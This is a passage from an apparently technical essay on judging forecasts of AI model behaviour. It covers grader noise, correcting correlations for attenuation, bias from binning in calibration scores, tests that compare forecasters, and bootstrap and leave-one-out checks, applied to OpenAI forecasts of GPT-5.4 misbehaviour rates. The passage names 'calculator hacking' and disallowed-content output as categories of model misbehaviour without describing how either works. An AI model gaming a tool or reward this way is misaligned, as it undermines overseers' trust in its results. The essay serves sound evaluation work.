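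Collecting more cases doesn't reduce the noise that comes from choices such as which grader to use. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders judge 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness made up 44% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies made up another 17%. The wording of the grading prompt made up less than 0.5%. In his safety and political-ideology examples, standard errors that ignore such choices were 53% to 70% too small. OpenAI used one grader for both its forecasts and its outcomes, so none of the intervals above account for how the results might change with a different grader.

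### Correcting for noise

Noise that is unrelated to anything else leaves the covariance of forecasts and outcomes unchanged on average, but it adds to both variances. Let S be the share of a variance that would remain without noise. (Psychologists call this share reliability, but it has nothing to do with the reliability term in Murphy's 1973 split.) The correlation then shrinks, or attenuates:

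Observed r = true r × √(Sf × So)

Suppose the true log rates for one category have a variance of 0.1 from release to release, and each forecast and outcome is based on ten flagged replies. The noise variance is then 1/10, so true variation makes up half of the observed variance in both the forecasts and the outcomes, and even a perfect method would have an r of only 0.5. The observed standard deviations would be about 41% too high. The ratio of the forecast standard deviation to the outcome standard deviation would still be right, because both are equally noisy. Noise in the forecasts alone would raise the ratio, and noise in the outcomes alone would lower it.

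Across all 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the rates differ so much that noise barely affects r. If the forecasts and the outcomes each came from about 200,000 conversations, the average noise variance is 0.07 for the forecasts and 0.04 for the outcomes, compared with total variances of 2.6 and 2.2. The shares of variance not due to noise are therefore 0.97 and 0.98, and correcting for noise raises r from 0.88 to 0.90. Noise has a larger effect on the squared error, making up about 16% of it, or about 35% when calculator hacking is excluded. The forecast error for calculator hacking is more than five times what chance in the counts would typically produce.

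Correcting for noise on both sides estimates how well the simulation would do with unlimited data. To judge the forecasts OpenAI actually issued, one should correct only for noise in the outcomes, because a forecast's noise affects anyone who relies on it. This correction gives an r of 0.89.

The correction is unreliable when S is small or poorly known. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how hard a training image is for a model to learn. They estimated S from two training runs, separately for each of 100 classes of about 500 images. In 70 classes, the formula gave a correlation above 1 or below −1, which is impossible. This happens because the formula divides by an estimate that can be close to zero. Li and Ni prove that the expected squared error of the corrected value is infinite, even if the runs used to estimate S are separate from the runs used to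 calculate r.

They propose correcting only when both shares are significantly above zero, and dividing by the upper end of each share's plausible range, which makes the correction smaller. They simulated cases with a true correlation of 0.4 and shares of 0.2.

| Number of cases | Runs in which the rule made no correction | MSE of the uncorrected r | MSE with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
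| 100 | 75% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 12% | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With that much noise, an evaluator with 20 tasks should not correct r. The correction for GPT-5.4 is safer because the noise variance is estimated from the counts rather than by comparing two runs, and because both shares are close to 1.

The formula also requires the noise in the forecasts to be unrelated to the noise in the outcomes. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of two measures taken from the same training run had a correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 made the estimated correlation 0.15 too high. A grader that misgrades the same kinds of reply before and after release could have a similar effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that changes in context could shift language models' ratings by 69 to 85 points, and concluded that systematic errors like these can exaggerate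 or reverse a relationship instead of weakening it. In those cases, dividing by √(Sf × So) would make the result worse.

### How bins distort reliability and resolution

Random variation in outcomes inflates the reliability term in Murphy's 1973 split. In a group of nₖ forecasts whose events each have a true probability of pₖ, the observed frequency has a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ. The reliability term squares the gap between forecast and observed frequency, so on average this variance adds to it. The term also weights each group by its size, which cancels nₖ, so each group adds pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N, where N is the total number of forecasts.

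Average excess in the reliability term = (1/N) Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), summed over groups

Even if the probabilities in the earlier 20 forecasts of 10%, 40% and 90% were exactly right, chance would produce an average reliability error of (0.09 + 0.24 + 0.09)/20 = 0.021. The invented forecaster's error was only 0.0075, so the forecasts that looked too extreme are no real evidence of miscalibration. Chance also spreads the groups' observed frequencies apart, which raises resolution by 0.015 on average in this case.

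The excess grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the number of forecasts. Ten bins with true frequencies of 20% or 80% would add 0.08 with 20 forecasts and 0.0016 with a thousand. Using fewer, wider bins reduces the excess, but forecasts that are too high can then cancel out forecasts that are too low in the same bin, making the reliability error too small.

Isotonic regression avoids choosing bins. It replaces the forecasts with the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease as the original forecast rises, which form a staircase. Miscalibration is the resulting improvement in the score. The fit can still reflect luck rather than a real pattern. Suppose a forecaster gives five events chances of 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and only the last two happen. The staircase jumps from 0 to 1, so the whole Brier score of 0.108 counts as miscalibration and the forecaster's discrimination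 appears perfect.

Linear recalibration fits a straight line instead, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did. It estimates only two numbers, so it fits chance variation less closely, although with five events it would still attribute 0.073 to miscalibration. But it can miss a curved pattern, such as forecasts that are too extreme only near 0 and 1. Dimitriadis and Puke prefer the line because isotonic regression tends to overfit and nobody has fully worked out how its errors behave in data collected over time.

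### Testing one component at a time

The usual way to compare two forecasters is the Diebold–Mariano test, which tests whether chance could explain the difference between their average scores. Dimitriadis and Puke add tests for equal miscalibration and for equal discrimination.

Equal miscalibration could mean that both forecasters are perfectly calibrated or that both are miscalibrated by the same amount. Estimated miscalibration can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, the estimates pile up just above zero and the normal distribution doesn't describe them. The test therefore calculates a p-value for each possibility and reports the larger one, so it finds a difference only if it rejects both. The test of equal discrimination works the same way. In most simulations with 500 cases, the tests gave false alarms no more often than intended. When the forecasters differed in only one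 component, the tests detected the difference more often than the Diebold–Mariano test did, because random variation in the other component didn't obscure it.

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the tests to two surveys that forecast American inflation a year ahead, one of professional forecasters and one of ordinary consumers. Over 154 quarters, from 1982 to 2020, the professionals had the better average score, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.284). The two groups were about equally well calibrated. The professionals were significantly better at discrimination (p = 0.037), and the test couldn't rule out that the consumers had none. The professionals' advantage is plausible, since they follow the economy for a living. The evidence for it is moderate, because a strict adjustment for testing the score and both components would raise the p-value from 0.037 to 0.11.

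These tests would be unreliable for a table of 20 related AI tasks. They assume that all the pairs come from one stable process and that dependence between them fades with distance, as it does between quarters many years apart. But a misjudgment of a model's general strength can affect every task. Tasks also have no natural order, so the correction for dependence between neighbouring cases would change if someone sorted the table differently. Finally, the tests assume that averages are roughly normally distributed, but calculator hacking alone produces most of the squared error in the GPT-5.4 data.

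With 20 cases, even the difference in average scores is uncertain. The simulation's mean squared log error was 0.18 higher than that of persistence, with a standard error of 0.43 if the categories are treated as independent. The skill of −0.30 is therefore weak evidence that persistence is the better method.

### Resampling and leaving out whole groups

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a separate formula for each component. The analyst randomly draws pairs from the data, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, then recalculates the bias, the ratio and r. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each component forms its interval.

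One should draw whole task families and keep every pair in each, because drawing single pairs would treat related tasks as independent. Drawing whole models with all their tasks shows how the forecasts might do for new models.

This requires many groups. OpenAI's forecasts of disallowed content cover only three releases, which can form just ten different resamples, and one in nine draws will on average be the same release three times. Bowyer and colleagues found that both bootstrap intervals and the usual ones were too narrow in small tests, and that the standard correction for grouped questions didn't fix this.

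With few groups, leaving out one case or group at a time is more informative. In the GPT-5.4 data, calculator hacking is the only category whose removal changes r much. Removing any other leaves r between 0.86 and 0.88. The 11 kinds of disallowed content alone have an r of 0.91 (interval 0.68 to 0.98), and the other nine categories have an r of 0.84 (interval 0.39 to 0.96). We therefore can't conclude from these data that the simulation works better for one group than for the other. Messing checked his three AI graders in a similar way. The terms involving graders made up 73% of the variance with all three graders and between 68% and 83% with any one left out, so no single grader was responsible for the large share.

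An evaluator could combine these checks as follows.

1. Decide whether the result should apply to new tasks, new models or both, and group the pairs to match.
2. Calculate the three components and their intervals from all the pairs, then recalculate the intervals with the number of groups in place of n, as a pessimistic check.
3. Leave out each pair in turn, then each group, and name the one that changes the result most.
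4. If there are dozens of groups, resample whole groups. To compare two forecasters, calculate the difference between them within each resample.
5. Estimate the noise from counts or repeated runs. Report the uncorrected r first, and add a corrected one only if S is well above zero on both sides and the two sides don't share errors.
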